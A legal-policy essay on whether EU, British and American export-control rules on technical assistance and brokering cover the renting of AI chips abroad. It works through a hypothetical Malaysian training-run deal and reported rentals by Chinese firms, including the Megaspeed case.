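# Export controls on technical assistance, brokering and services as models for regulating rented AI compute

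## What is rented when a company rents AI compute, and what can an export control attach to?

Export controls are laws that forbid certain exports unless the government has granted a licence. They were developed for things that cross borders, such as weapons, machine tools, chemicals, computer chips, and the software and technical information that go with them. Export law calls each of these an item, and a dual-use item if it has both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the main rules on dual-use exports are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. The European Union has a regulation on dual-use items, which member states' authorities apply.

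A service is not an item, but both legal systems contain some provisions on what people do for others, such as giving technical help to a foreign weapons programme or arranging a sale between two foreign countries. These provisions predate the current generation of AI, and their drafters did not have data centres in mind. They have become relevant because AI developers can now rent chips instead of owning them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries. Does the law on assistance and brokering already cover such rentals? If not, could it serve as the model for a rule that would?

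### What crosses the border

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Chips in a data centre do this work and stay there throughout, while the customer can be anywhere with a good connection. The customer contracts for a number of chips over some period, then uploads its data and training code to storage near them. Its engineers log in remotely, start the run, monitor the measurements and restart the run when a machine fails. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights so far. When training ends, the customer downloads the finished weights.

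Rented compute is computing power on AI chips that a customer uses over a network without owning or receiving the chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 submission to BIS, describes the product as "point-in-time computing power", which the provider can restrict or shut off at any stage. This description fits the computing power better than what the customer gets from it, because the customer keeps the results after access ends. A customer that loses access on day 60 of a 90-day training run still has its last checkpoint, which contains two thirds of the training, and can continue the run elsewhere.

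Compute providers offer different services. In the most basic arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider rents out and maintains servers, storage and networking, and the customer handles the software. In managed training, the provider's staff prepare, run or tune the customer's training, so the customer buys expertise as well as machine time. A reseller may supply neither. It contracts for capacity in someone else's data centre and resells it, or arranges a deal between the capacity's owner and the customer for a commission. The owner of the chips may then know only the reseller, not the customer.

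### The overseas rental trade

Heim and Egan noted in December 2023 that American export controls did not stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips through a cloud provider. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported one such deal, in which the Chinese technology group Tencent would rent 100,000 advanced chips from the American company Oracle, at data centres outside China, for $7 billion (summarised in Dina, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, 2026). The lease runs for five years and covers sites in South-East Asia, according to ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026). If the $7 billion covers all five years, Tencent pays about $14,000 per chip per year.

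European providers also rent chips to Chinese companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from the British firm Nscale (Dina, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, 2026). The contract, with ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring, brought in 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026). By December 2026 Nscale had deals at different stages, worth about $3 billion in total, with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. They included a plan for Tencent to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia (EconoTimes, *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements*, 2026).

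On 12 November 2026, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three unnamed people who said Chinese firms were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules. A week later, a new American rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and said the aim was to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

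### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the best-documented provider and also the most disputed. Alice Huang founded it in Singapore in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Thairath Online, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed had imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion up to November 2025, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

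Reuters has since reviewed 110 of the company's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. Its main account appears in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists individual deals. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is not a measure of revenue. The approvals are more useful for showing the chain behind a rental. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered servers from Aivres, a Californian manufacturer with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. An $897 million agreement with YTL DC South covered 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia for seven years. Megaspeed's Singapore and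 Malaysian companies had cloud-service agreements with each other worth about $300 million. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese group Alibaba, was the customer for computing services, and one entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems.

One agreement with Apex, for $1.1 billion, is written in units of computing speed. It covers 44,820 petaflops, where a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The hardware is likely the 249 GB300 modules in an $804 million order that Speedmatrix recorded in July 2025. If each module is a standard rack of 72 chips, and each chip does 2.5 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the order comes to exactly 44,820 petaflops. This is an inference from two numbers, but it would mean that the same machines appear once as goods bought and once as a service sold. American export law covered the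 purchase extensively but, at the time, barely covered the service.

Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used the computing power, or whether anyone obtained the American licences that some deals may have needed. AsiaOne adds that the documents do not show hardware reaching China or indicate whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely.

American authorities are conducting a criminal investigation into allegations that Megaspeed bought Nvidia processors on the pretext of equipping data centres in South-East Asia and routed them to Chinese customers, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). When Megaspeed signed these contracts, companies could rent chips to Chinese companies outside China but could not send restricted chips to China without a licence. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement of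 16 November 2026 that the investigation began in 2024. They added that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 (a month before the date on the $804 million order through Aivres) and that American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. They spoke only of criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Bloomberg has reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips, Nvidia's recent generation, at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang.

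Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It also listed Apex and Speedmatrix. A listing does not require proof of an offence. The filing cites a "significant risk" that the firms are "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says the company never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

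### Four things a control can attach to

A licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction or class of transactions. The agency can grant it, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as limits on who may use the goods. Most arguments about export controls are about what should trigger the need for a licence, and there are four possible triggers.

The most familiar thing an export control can attach to is an item. Governments publish lists of goods, software and technology with technical thresholds, and exporting anything above the threshold requires a licence for at least some destinations. American controls on AI chips began this way. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced list entries for advanced chips and the computers containing them, which it revised a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

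An export control can also attach to the destination, so the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. Advanced chips could go to Malaysia without a licence until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on those bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

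A control can also attach to the end use or the end user, whatever the destination. Under the Entity List, which is an end-user control, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country when a listed entity is a party to the transaction. An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. The November 2026 rule also includes an end-use control, which covers chips going to data centres that sell a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

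All three of these start from an item that somebody ships or hands over. The fourth object, a person's conduct, does not need one:

- European Union law can require a licence for technical assistance, meaning technical support or any other technical service, including advice and training given electronically.
- Brokering controls apply to a middleman who arranges the supply of controlled items between two foreign countries, even if the items never touch the middleman's own.
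- Section 744.6 of the EAR forbids a US person (an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere, an American company, or anyone in the United States) to give support to certain weapons programmes and other listed activities without a licence.

The choice matters because a company that sells chips and one that rents them out have different amounts of control after the contract is signed. In Heim and Egan's comparison, a government that licenses a chip export decides on the first destination and buyer but has little control over the chip afterwards. A cloud provider can check its customer again during the contract, see how much computing the customer uses, and cut the customer off. I think both sides of this comparison are somewhat overstated.

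US law still applies to a chip after export. The owner needs a licence to re-export it to China, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover in-country transfers, meaning changes of end use or end user within the same foreign country. The amount of computing a customer uses shows the size of its project but does not establish its purpose.

### One deal, in two variants

Consider a deal that is small by the standards of this trade:

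- A Malaysian company rents out 1,000 H100-class chips in its data centre for 90 days. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that needs an American licence for export to China. The chips were in Malaysia before the deal began.
- The customer is an AI firm with its headquarters in China, and its staff log in from there.
- A reseller in the Netherlands arranges the deal for a commission.
- An American engineer on the data centre's staff tunes the training run, so the deal includes some managed training.

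An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Chips in a large run spend much of that time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed (40% utilisation):

1,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). The run could therefore train a model with 70 billion weights on about 7 trillion tokens. Roughly 30 terabytes of text would go into Malaysia, and about 140 gigabytes of weights, which fit on a portable drive, would come out. The same rule gives a similar total, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is still a capable model, though well short of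 the frontier in late 2026.

It is also well short of the best-known American reporting threshold, 10^26 operations, which these 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. An executive order of October 2023, which Heim and Egan discuss, set that threshold for reporting foreign customers' training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The cost is also modest. Speedmatrix ordered 2,362 H100 servers for $578 million, or about $245,000 each. At the usual eight chips per server, buying 1,000 chips would cost around $31 million. Renting them for 90 days at Tencent's apparent rate would cost about $3.5 million, though the rate for a short lease would probably be higher than for a five-year one.

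In the chatbot variant, the customer is training an ordinary chatbot. In the weapons variant, the data centre's operator learns during the run that the customer wants the model for weapons design.

No chip crosses a border in either variant, and the chips' only destination has been Malaysia. An export control could still attach to the Chinese customer, as a possible end user, or to the conduct of a Malaysian company, a Dutch reseller and an American engineer, each of whom answers to a different government. The weapons and chatbot variants involve the same machines, parties and price, but differ in the model's purpose and what the data centre's operator knows about it.

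## What do European rules on technical assistance cover, and does renting compute fall under them?

European Union law has covered technical assistance since 2000, and its definition is broad enough to describe much of what a compute provider does. But a provider needs a licence only if its help relates to an item on the EU's control list and that item may be intended for a weapons programme or certain military uses. Most commercial AI training therefore falls outside the rule, however "technical assistance" is interpreted.

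### From the purpose of the help to the item

The Council of the European Union's *Council Joint Action of 22 June 2000* (2000) introduced the rule as a foreign policy measure. It required member states to pass laws binding companies, but did not bind companies itself. Those laws had to ban or require a licence for technical assistance that a person established in the European Community gave outside it, if the assistance was for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles able to carry them. For other military uses in countries under an arms embargo, member states only had to consider controlling assistance.

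The Joint Action covered help according to its purpose. An engineer who advised a foreign nerve-gas plant fell under it even if the plant used only ordinary industrial equipment. The control lists mattered only for spoken help, which the Council exempted unless it related to a listed item.

The present law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), binds companies directly. According to its preamble, the Lisbon Treaty clarified that cross-border technical assistance falls within the Union's own powers. The Regulation keeps the 2000 definition almost word for word and adds advice and help given "by electronic means". It also covers help given from inside the EU, so a technician no longer has to travel to come under the rule. But Article 8, the operative provision, applies only to assistance "related to dual-use items listed in Annex I", the EU's common control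 list, so it leaves out help with unlisted equipment.

### Who counts as a provider

The European Parliament and Council define a provider of technical assistance by location, with three alternatives:

- anyone who gives the assistance from EU territory into a non-EU country;
- a person or company resident or established in a member state who gives it within a non-EU country;
- a person or company resident or established in a member state who gives it to a resident of a non-EU country on a temporary stay in the EU.

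An American cloud company whose staff in Ireland help a customer in Shanghai is a provider of technical assistance. So is a Dutch company that does technical work in a Malaysian data centre, or a German company that teaches visiting Chinese engineers. Citizenship doesn't matter, so a French engineer who lives in Kuala Lumpur and works there for a Malaysian firm is not a provider, but a Malaysian engineer who lives in Paris and advises clients in Kuala Lumpur is. Because a subsidiary is a separate legal person, a European company can probably keep a rental outside the Regulation by contracting through a Malaysian subsidiary, as long as its staff in Europe do none of the technical work.

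Nscale's rental to ByteDance falls outside for a simpler reason: neither Britain nor Norway belongs to the EU.

### How Article 8 works

If the help relates to an item in Annex I, the next question is what the item is for. Article 8 borrows its list of uses from Article 4, the catch-all control on exports of unlisted items:

- any use "in connection with" the development, production, handling or upkeep of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the development, production or upkeep of missiles that can deliver them;
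- a military end use, if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo;
- use as parts for military goods that somebody exported from a member state illegally.

The rules on weapons of mass destruction cover AI training reasonably well. Chips that train a model to design a nerve agent are two steps away from the weapon, but the phrase "in connection with" is loose enough that it could cover them. The rules on conventional weapons are a poor fit. Article 4 defines military end use as incorporation into military goods, the use of "production, test or analytical equipment" to develop, make or maintain them, or the use of unfinished products in an arms factory. A cluster that trains a targeting model might count as analytical equipment. The embargo condition is another obstacle if a Chinese customer buys computing time on chips in Malaysia, which is under no EU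 embargo.

China may not count as a country under an arms embargo for the purposes of the Regulation. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that the heads of state and government issued in June 1989. The Regulation's definition covers only embargoes imposed by a Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. On a literal reading, a Chinese conventional weapons project is therefore not an Article 4 use, though a national authority might read the definition more broadly.

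An Article 4 use triggers a licence requirement only when the national authority acts. If the authority informs the provider that the items "are or may be intended" for such a use, the provider needs a licence, so a mere possibility is enough. The provider must notify the authority only if it is itself aware that the items are intended for such a use, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Article 8 does not require providers to investigate their customers, although the preamble calls for companies to screen transactions for risk.

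The authority's notice is probably the more useful of these triggers for a rented cluster. If an intelligence service learns that a customer is working on missiles, it can have the licensing authority write to the cloud provider, which must then stop the service or apply for a licence. But no authority receives a list of rentals, so it has to learn about the customer some other way.

Notification by the provider may be too slow for a training run. Article 8 covers a provider who "proposes to provide" assistance. It sets no deadline for the authority's decision and does not expressly require the provider to wait for it. National law governs the time for processing a licence application. If an operator notifies the authority on day 60 of a 90-day run and the authority takes a month to decide, the training can finish by then.

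Some of the exemptions concern public agencies, member states' armed forces and certain missile technology. Others could matter to a compute provider:

- Help given "within or into" a short list of partner countries, including the United States, Japan, Britain and Norway, or towards their residents. A Dutch company that runs chips in Norway for a Chinese customer could argue that it gives its help within Norway. The help also reaches into China, and the wording does not settle which matters.
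- The transfer of information that is already public. Much of the know-how of large-scale training is in published papers, so a provider may pass that on. Running the customer's job is more than a transfer of information.
- The minimum necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair items that have an export licence. This would cover a technician who keeps exported servers running, but hardly one who tunes the customer's model.

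Member states may extend the authority's power to items outside Annex I, and may also require a licence when a provider merely has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. Both options are limited to the uses in Article 4, so neither allows a state to control the training of an ordinary chatbot.

A provider that needs a licence applies to the member state where it is established and gives the location, description and quantity of the items, the end user, and the end user's exact location. An operator can easily describe 1,000 chips in one building, but it is harder to give the exact location of a customer whose staff can log in from anywhere. Before deciding, the authority must consult any member state that has refused an essentially identical transaction, which is a sensible precaution when a customer can switch suppliers within days.

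### Is computing power a technical service?

The case for including rentals rests on the phrase "any other technical service" in the definition, since operating a cluster is a technical service in ordinary English. The definition also refers to electronic means, so a rental can count even if the customer is far away. The forms of assistance it lists follow the words "such as", so the list is not complete.

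The definition's grammar is less favourable to including rented compute. It covers "any technical support related to" a series of activities, from repairs and development to testing and maintenance. "Any other technical service" may be a separate category, or it may be the last activity in the series, in which case the law covers only support for such a service, not the service itself. The forms of assistance listed in the definition are instruction, advice, training (of people, not models), consulting and the passing on of skills, all of which involve somebody with expertise helping somebody else. Lawyers commonly read general words at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, and running a customer's own code on a server is not much like giving expert help.

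The rest of the Regulation also counts somewhat against including rentals. Its definition of export covers making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. The European Parliament and Council therefore considered remote access, but they wrote the rule about software and technology, not computing power. The preamble proposes general licences or common interpretations for "transmissions to a cloud". These would help an exporter that stores controlled files on somebody else's servers, which is a different case from a foreign customer running calculations there.

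An authority that wanted to apply the rules to a bare rental would have a stronger argument if it started from maintenance, which is explicitly part of the definition. Suppose a technician replaces a failed module during a run that serves a weapons project. The technician is doing technical work on a chip that, if it is on the list, is being used for a forbidden purpose. But the chip belongs to the technician's employer, and assistance presumably means helping someone else. The customer benefits only indirectly from the repair.

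Bare rental is probably not technical assistance, but managed training almost certainly is. Staff who debug a customer's code, choose its settings and tune its training run are supplying advice and skills, whether on site or over a network. Even a contract for bare machines can include some technical assistance, because a customer that rents 1,000 chips usually expects engineers to help when a run stalls.

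Article 8 covers managed training only if the service relates to a listed item. Most of the engineer's work concerns the model, but tuning a run also involves getting the chips to work together efficiently. If the chips are listed, this should be enough of a link for Article 8 to apply.

### Are AI chips on the EU list?

The 2025 update probably left out AI processors, at least in part, and the 2026 update probably added them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced all of Annex I from 15 November 2025. A summary of the changes, *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), lists a new entry for integrated circuits, 3A501.a.16. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025) gives field-programmable logic devices, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture, as the example of the new controls on advanced computing. Neither account mentions AI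 processors.

Finland's national control list is indirect evidence that the EU list probably still omitted at least some AI chips in July 2026. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026), which appeared that month, reports that Finland's list covers high-performance chips such as GPUs (the type Nvidia makes) and TPUs (Google's equivalent). The 2025 update to the EU list was already in force by then, and a country has little reason to list nationally what the EU list already controls.

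Annex I also has older entries for computers, which measure speed as "adjusted peak performance". The European Commission defines this by arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, while AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The measure therefore misses most of what makes an H100 useful for AI, though a large enough server could still score highly on it.

The 2026 update looks more relevant because it adds some advanced computing circuits, including chips with "one or more digital processing units", as The Brussels Times reports in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* by the trade-software company AEB. Neither source gives a performance threshold, but the American control-list entry for AI chips uses the same phrase and covers any such chip with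 a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so an H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. If the EU has adopted anything close to the American threshold, H100s have been on its list since 20 November, the day after the American rule on remote access took effect.

Before that date, Article 8 may not have covered help with an H100, even when the help was related to weapons, except in states that had extended the article to unlisted items. Finland's national list would not have changed this, because Article 8 refers only to Annex I.

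The Commission can now update the list faster by adding items that all EU member states have separately agreed to control. For years it followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on control lists by consensus. Russia is a member and has vetoed additions since 2022, as Helder explains. Britain is making similar changes. A government notice, which the website Mr. Sanctions reproduces in *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), gave 1 December 2026 as the planned date for new British controls on technologies including advanced computing.

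Listing a chip restricts its export more than its rental. If the H100 is on the list, a company needs a licence to ship one from Rotterdam to Shanghai, whatever the buyer wants it for. Renting the same buyer a chip that stays in Rotterdam requires a licence only for an Article 4 use, and perhaps not even then.

### German, Dutch and British rules

Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance has its own provisions on technical assistance, which resemble the Joint Action of 2000. They apply if the help itself is for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military use in an embargoed country, whether or not a listed item is involved. They also apply to German citizens abroad. A German engineer who lives in Kuala Lumpur and works for a Malaysian company is outside the EU definition of a provider, but could still need a German licence to work on a nerve-agent model.

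The Netherlands regulates technical assistance and brokering together in its Strategic Services Act. Under that Act, it has extended its brokering controls to unlisted items, while Germany has not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). According to the same note, 15 of the 27 member states require a licence to export unlisted items when the exporter has grounds for suspecting a forbidden use, and Belgium does so in two of its regions. Germany and the Netherlands do not. These rules cover exports and brokering, but Article 8 gives member states the same choices on technical assistance. A cloud provider with sites in several member states therefore cannot assume that the same standard of suspicion applies in all of them.

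British guidance covers remote access in more detail than the EU Regulation does. Under *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), the destination of a transfer is the recipient's location, wherever the servers are. A company in London may keep controlled designs on a server in Singapore without a licence if only people in Britain open them, but it needs a licence before a colleague in Shanghai opens them. Responsibility lies "exclusively with the owner of the technology, not with the service provider". Britain does not count it as a licensable transfer when a foreign customer uploads its own controlled technology to a British server and later retrieves it.

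The guidance in effect treats the cloud provider as a warehouse. That comparison fits the training data, which the customer brings in, better than the weights, which are created on the provider's machines. The guidance requires a licence when people based in Britain send abroad controlled technology that they created there. A customer in China who trains a model on chips in Britain does not clearly fit that description. This matters only if the weights are controlled technology, and an ordinary chatbot's weights are unlikely to be.

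The British guidance covers technical assistance separately. A person in Great Britain needs a licence to assist a person or place outside the United Kingdom if the help is for weapons of mass destruction. The guidance does not mention any requirement that the help involve a listed item, so a British company that tuned a training run for a foreign nuclear weapons programme would need a licence whichever chips it used.

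### The Malaysian deal under these rules

Article 8 does not apply to anyone in the Malaysian deal, in either variant. The operator and the American engineer are not resident or established in the EU and do not work from there. The Dutch reseller is established in the EU but gives no technical help, so the relevant rules for it are those on brokering. If it also ran a technical helpdesk for the customer from Amsterdam, it would become a provider of technical assistance.

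The results depend on the nationality of the company doing the work. The table assumes that H100s are on the EU list and that the weapons variant involves chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

| Who does the work | Chatbot variant | Weapons variant |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator and American engineer (original deal) | No licence | No licence |
| Dutch company, bare rental in Malaysia | No licence | Probably no licence, since bare rental is probably not technical assistance |
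| Dutch company, managed training in Malaysia | No licence | The company must notify the Dutch authority, which may require a licence |
| British company, managed training from London | No licence | Licence required |

The duty to notify depends on what the provider of the assistance itself knows. If a Dutch firm supplied only the tuning, and the Malaysian operator discovered the model's purpose but did not tell the firm, the firm would have no duty to notify.

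Adding more chips to Annex I would not change the chatbot column. The Commission can amend the list itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but the list contains only goods, software and technology. To require a licence for an ordinary training run, the EU would have to amend the Regulation to cover computing power explicitly and add a trigger unconnected with weapons, such as the size of the run or the location of the customer's headquarters. The Commission began an evaluation of the whole Regulation in June 2026 and planned a public consultation for July, according to its *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

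The EU has added a licensing trigger for a single technology before. Article 5 of the 2021 Regulation lets authorities require a licence to export unlisted surveillance tools if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Article 8, which covers technical assistance, does not refer to this control. A European company can therefore need a licence to sell spyware to a foreign police force, but Article 8 does not require one on human-rights grounds if the company only gives technical help with spyware the force already has.

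## Do brokering controls reach cloud resellers and other middlemen?

Brokering rules probably don't cover the Dutch reseller in the Malaysian deal, because they apply to the supply of an item and renting chips doesn't move them. The reseller does act much like an arms broker, a business governments have licensed since the 1990s. It brings a customer and a data centre together for a commission, without owning chips or giving technical help. The rules are more likely to cover a company that buys chips in one country and places them in another.

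### Why governments control brokers

Ordinary export controls apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them, so British controls of this kind do not cover a dealer in London who arranges a shipment between two other countries. This gap became a scandal in Britain after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The Independent reported that journalists had found documents in eastern Zaire suggesting that British-based companies or individuals had helped to supply Rwandan extremists with arms from third countries. The alleged organiser was Mil-Tec, a company registered in the Isle of Man.

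*The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2007), a United Nations report by a group of government experts, describes a broker as someone who brings parties together and arranges or facilitates a possible deal in return for some benefit. The broker need not own the weapons, and the weapons need not pass through the country where the broker works. A broker might find the business opportunity, introduce the parties, or help with the contract, paperwork or payments. Each of these tasks has a counterpart in the rental of AI chips.

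The EU's main text on arms brokering is the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2003/468/CFSP* (2003), which requires member states to control brokering on their territory and license each deal. It covers dealers who own the arms as well as go-betweens who do not. Member states may choose whether to keep a register of brokers and control what their brokers do abroad. Many governments have not adopted these two measures. Holtom's *Implementation of the EU Common Position on the Control of Arms Brokering* (2009) cites a 2008 survey of states worldwide in which 28 states reported licensing brokering deals, 22 required brokers to register and 14 controlled brokering abroad.

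Britain is among the countries whose brokering controls extend abroad. In June 2026 a London court convicted David Greenhalgh, a British national, of brokering aircraft, missiles and thousands of rifles for destinations including Sudan and Libya. O'Kane (2026) reports in *UK arms dealers convicted of illegally brokering weapons deals* that Greenhalgh worked through a group of companies in several jurisdictions, but British controls applied to him wherever he did business.

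### Article 6 of the EU Regulation

The EU extended brokering controls to dual-use items in 2009. The current rule is Article 6 of the European Union's Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which defines brokering services in two ways:

- negotiating or arranging deals in which somebody buys, sells or supplies dual-use items "from a third country to any other third country", where a third country is one outside the EU;
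- buying or selling dual-use items that are in one third country in order to transfer them to another.

A broker is anyone who provides such services from EU territory into a third country. Since 2021 this has included people and companies not resident in the EU (Bird & Bird, *New EU export controls*, 2021). The Regulation therefore treats a Singaporean trader who negotiates while visiting Rotterdam as a broker, but not a Dutch trader who negotiates from Kuala Lumpur.

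The triggers match those for technical assistance in Article 8. The rule covers listed items that may be intended for one of the weapons-related uses in Article 4, and a broker needs a licence only if the national authority requires one. Member states can extend the rule in the same ways. If no Article 4 use is involved, a broker in Amsterdam can arrange the sale of any number of listed chips from Taiwan to Malaysia without an EU brokering licence.

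The definition leaves out anyone who provides only transport, financial services, insurance or general advertising. In the chip trade, that exempts the airline that carries the servers and the bank that finances them.

### Part 129 of the American arms rules

The American rules are older and stricter, but they apply to weapons. They form Part 129 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. The department issued the first *Registration and Licensing of Brokers* (1997) in December of that year. The US State Department's current text defines brokering as any action on behalf of another to facilitate the manufacture, export or transfer of a defence article or defence service, expressly including arranging a "loan, or lease". In most cases, regular employees acting for their employer do not count as brokers, nor do affiliates acting for each other.

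One deal is enough to make someone a broker. A broker must register every year, pay a fee and report the past year's deals. Many deals also need approval in advance, including nearly all deals in foreign-made arms, except those that stay among American allies. Every deal involving a country on the State Department's list of embargoed destinations, which includes China, needs approval, and the policy is to refuse it. Anyone who knows or has reason to know of brokering that involves such a country must tell the department immediately.

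The brokering rules in Part 129 cover Americans anywhere, foreigners in the United States, and foreign companies that Americans own or control. The State Department presumes control when Americans hold at least 25% of the voting shares, unless a single foreign holder has as much or more. The rules therefore cover a Dutch subsidiary of an American cloud company but not an independent Dutch company.

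Part 129 does not cover most dealings in AI chips, whoever the broker is, because the chips come under the EAR. The State Department's definition of brokering excludes arranging the export of items subject to the EAR, as well as re-exports and transfers that the EAR allow. Part 129 is still useful as a model because it covers services and leases, which Article 6 does not mention.

### Four middlemen

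A **reseller of cloud capacity** is the simplest case under Article 6. It arranges a contract for computing time, and the chips stay in Malaysia. Even if "supply" included remote use, no chip would go from one third country to another. It would also be a stretch to say that the reseller arranges the supply of the model weights, since the customer makes them itself and downloads its own file. The weights are still the basis for the best counterargument, because they do travel from Malaysia to China at the end of training and could, in the weapons variant, count as software or technology for a weapons programme.

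An **online marketplace for idle chips** matches owners with spare capacity to customers who want it. A site that only displays offers might also rely on the exemption for general advertising. A site that sets the price, draws up the contract and collects the payment is arranging transactions, but these are still for computing time rather than hardware. The same site would become a broker if it let an owner in Singapore sell used servers to a buyer in Indonesia.

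A **company that buys chips and leases them to a data centre** can fall under Article 6 today. If a Dutch company had placed Speedmatrix's order with Aivres, for delivery from California to Malaysia, it would have been buying items in one third country to transfer them to another, even though it planned to lease them out afterwards. If it had bought chips already in Malaysia and leased them back to the same data centre, the definition would not apply because nothing would move.

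Banks also finance equipment by buying it and leasing it out, so a lessor could claim to be providing an exempt financial service. The EU text leaves open whether the exemption would apply. For weapons, the State Department treats a bank as losing its exemption if it holds title to the arms, even if it never has custody of them.

A lessor that counts as a broker will still rarely need a licence. It knows which data centre will receive the chips, but not who will rent them in the third year of a five-year lease. When the chips are delivered, there is no Article 4 use to report unless the authority has intelligence about the data centre itself.

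A **consultant who finds capacity for a customer** is a broker under the United Nations experts' definition, which includes finders. Under Article 6, the consultant has the same defence as the reseller and can also argue that making an introduction falls short of negotiating. If the consultant also advises the customer on setting up its training run, the consultant may be giving technical assistance instead.

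The two laws have different gaps. The table compares Article 6 as it stands with Part 129 as its wording would apply if the State Department added computing power to its list of defence services.

| Middleman | Article 6 today | Part 129, if it covered computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller on commission | Not a broker | Broker |
| Reseller that buys capacity and resells it | Not a broker | Doubtful, since it acts for itself |
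| Marketplace | Not a broker for rentals | Broker if it helps to conclude deals |
| Lessor of chips | Broker if it buys them for transfer between third countries | Doubtful, since it acts for itself |
| Consultant | Not a broker | Broker |

EU brokering controls cover people who trade on their own account, but they require an item to move. The State Department's rules cover leases and services, but only if the middleman acts "on behalf of another". A definition suited to compute would have to cover middlemen who trade on their own account and not require anything to cross a border.

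### The Dutch reseller

In the chatbot variant, the reseller needs no licence, because training an ordinary chatbot is not an Article 4 use. The weapons variant is harder to decide, partly because Dutch law adds to the EU rule. The Strategic Services Act, as published in Wettenbank's *Wet strategische diensten* (2024), covers brokering unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction once the foreign minister has notified the broker, so it would not matter whether the H100 is on the EU list. But for a broker working from Amsterdam, this provision uses the EU definition of brokering, so it would apply only if the chips went from one third country to another.

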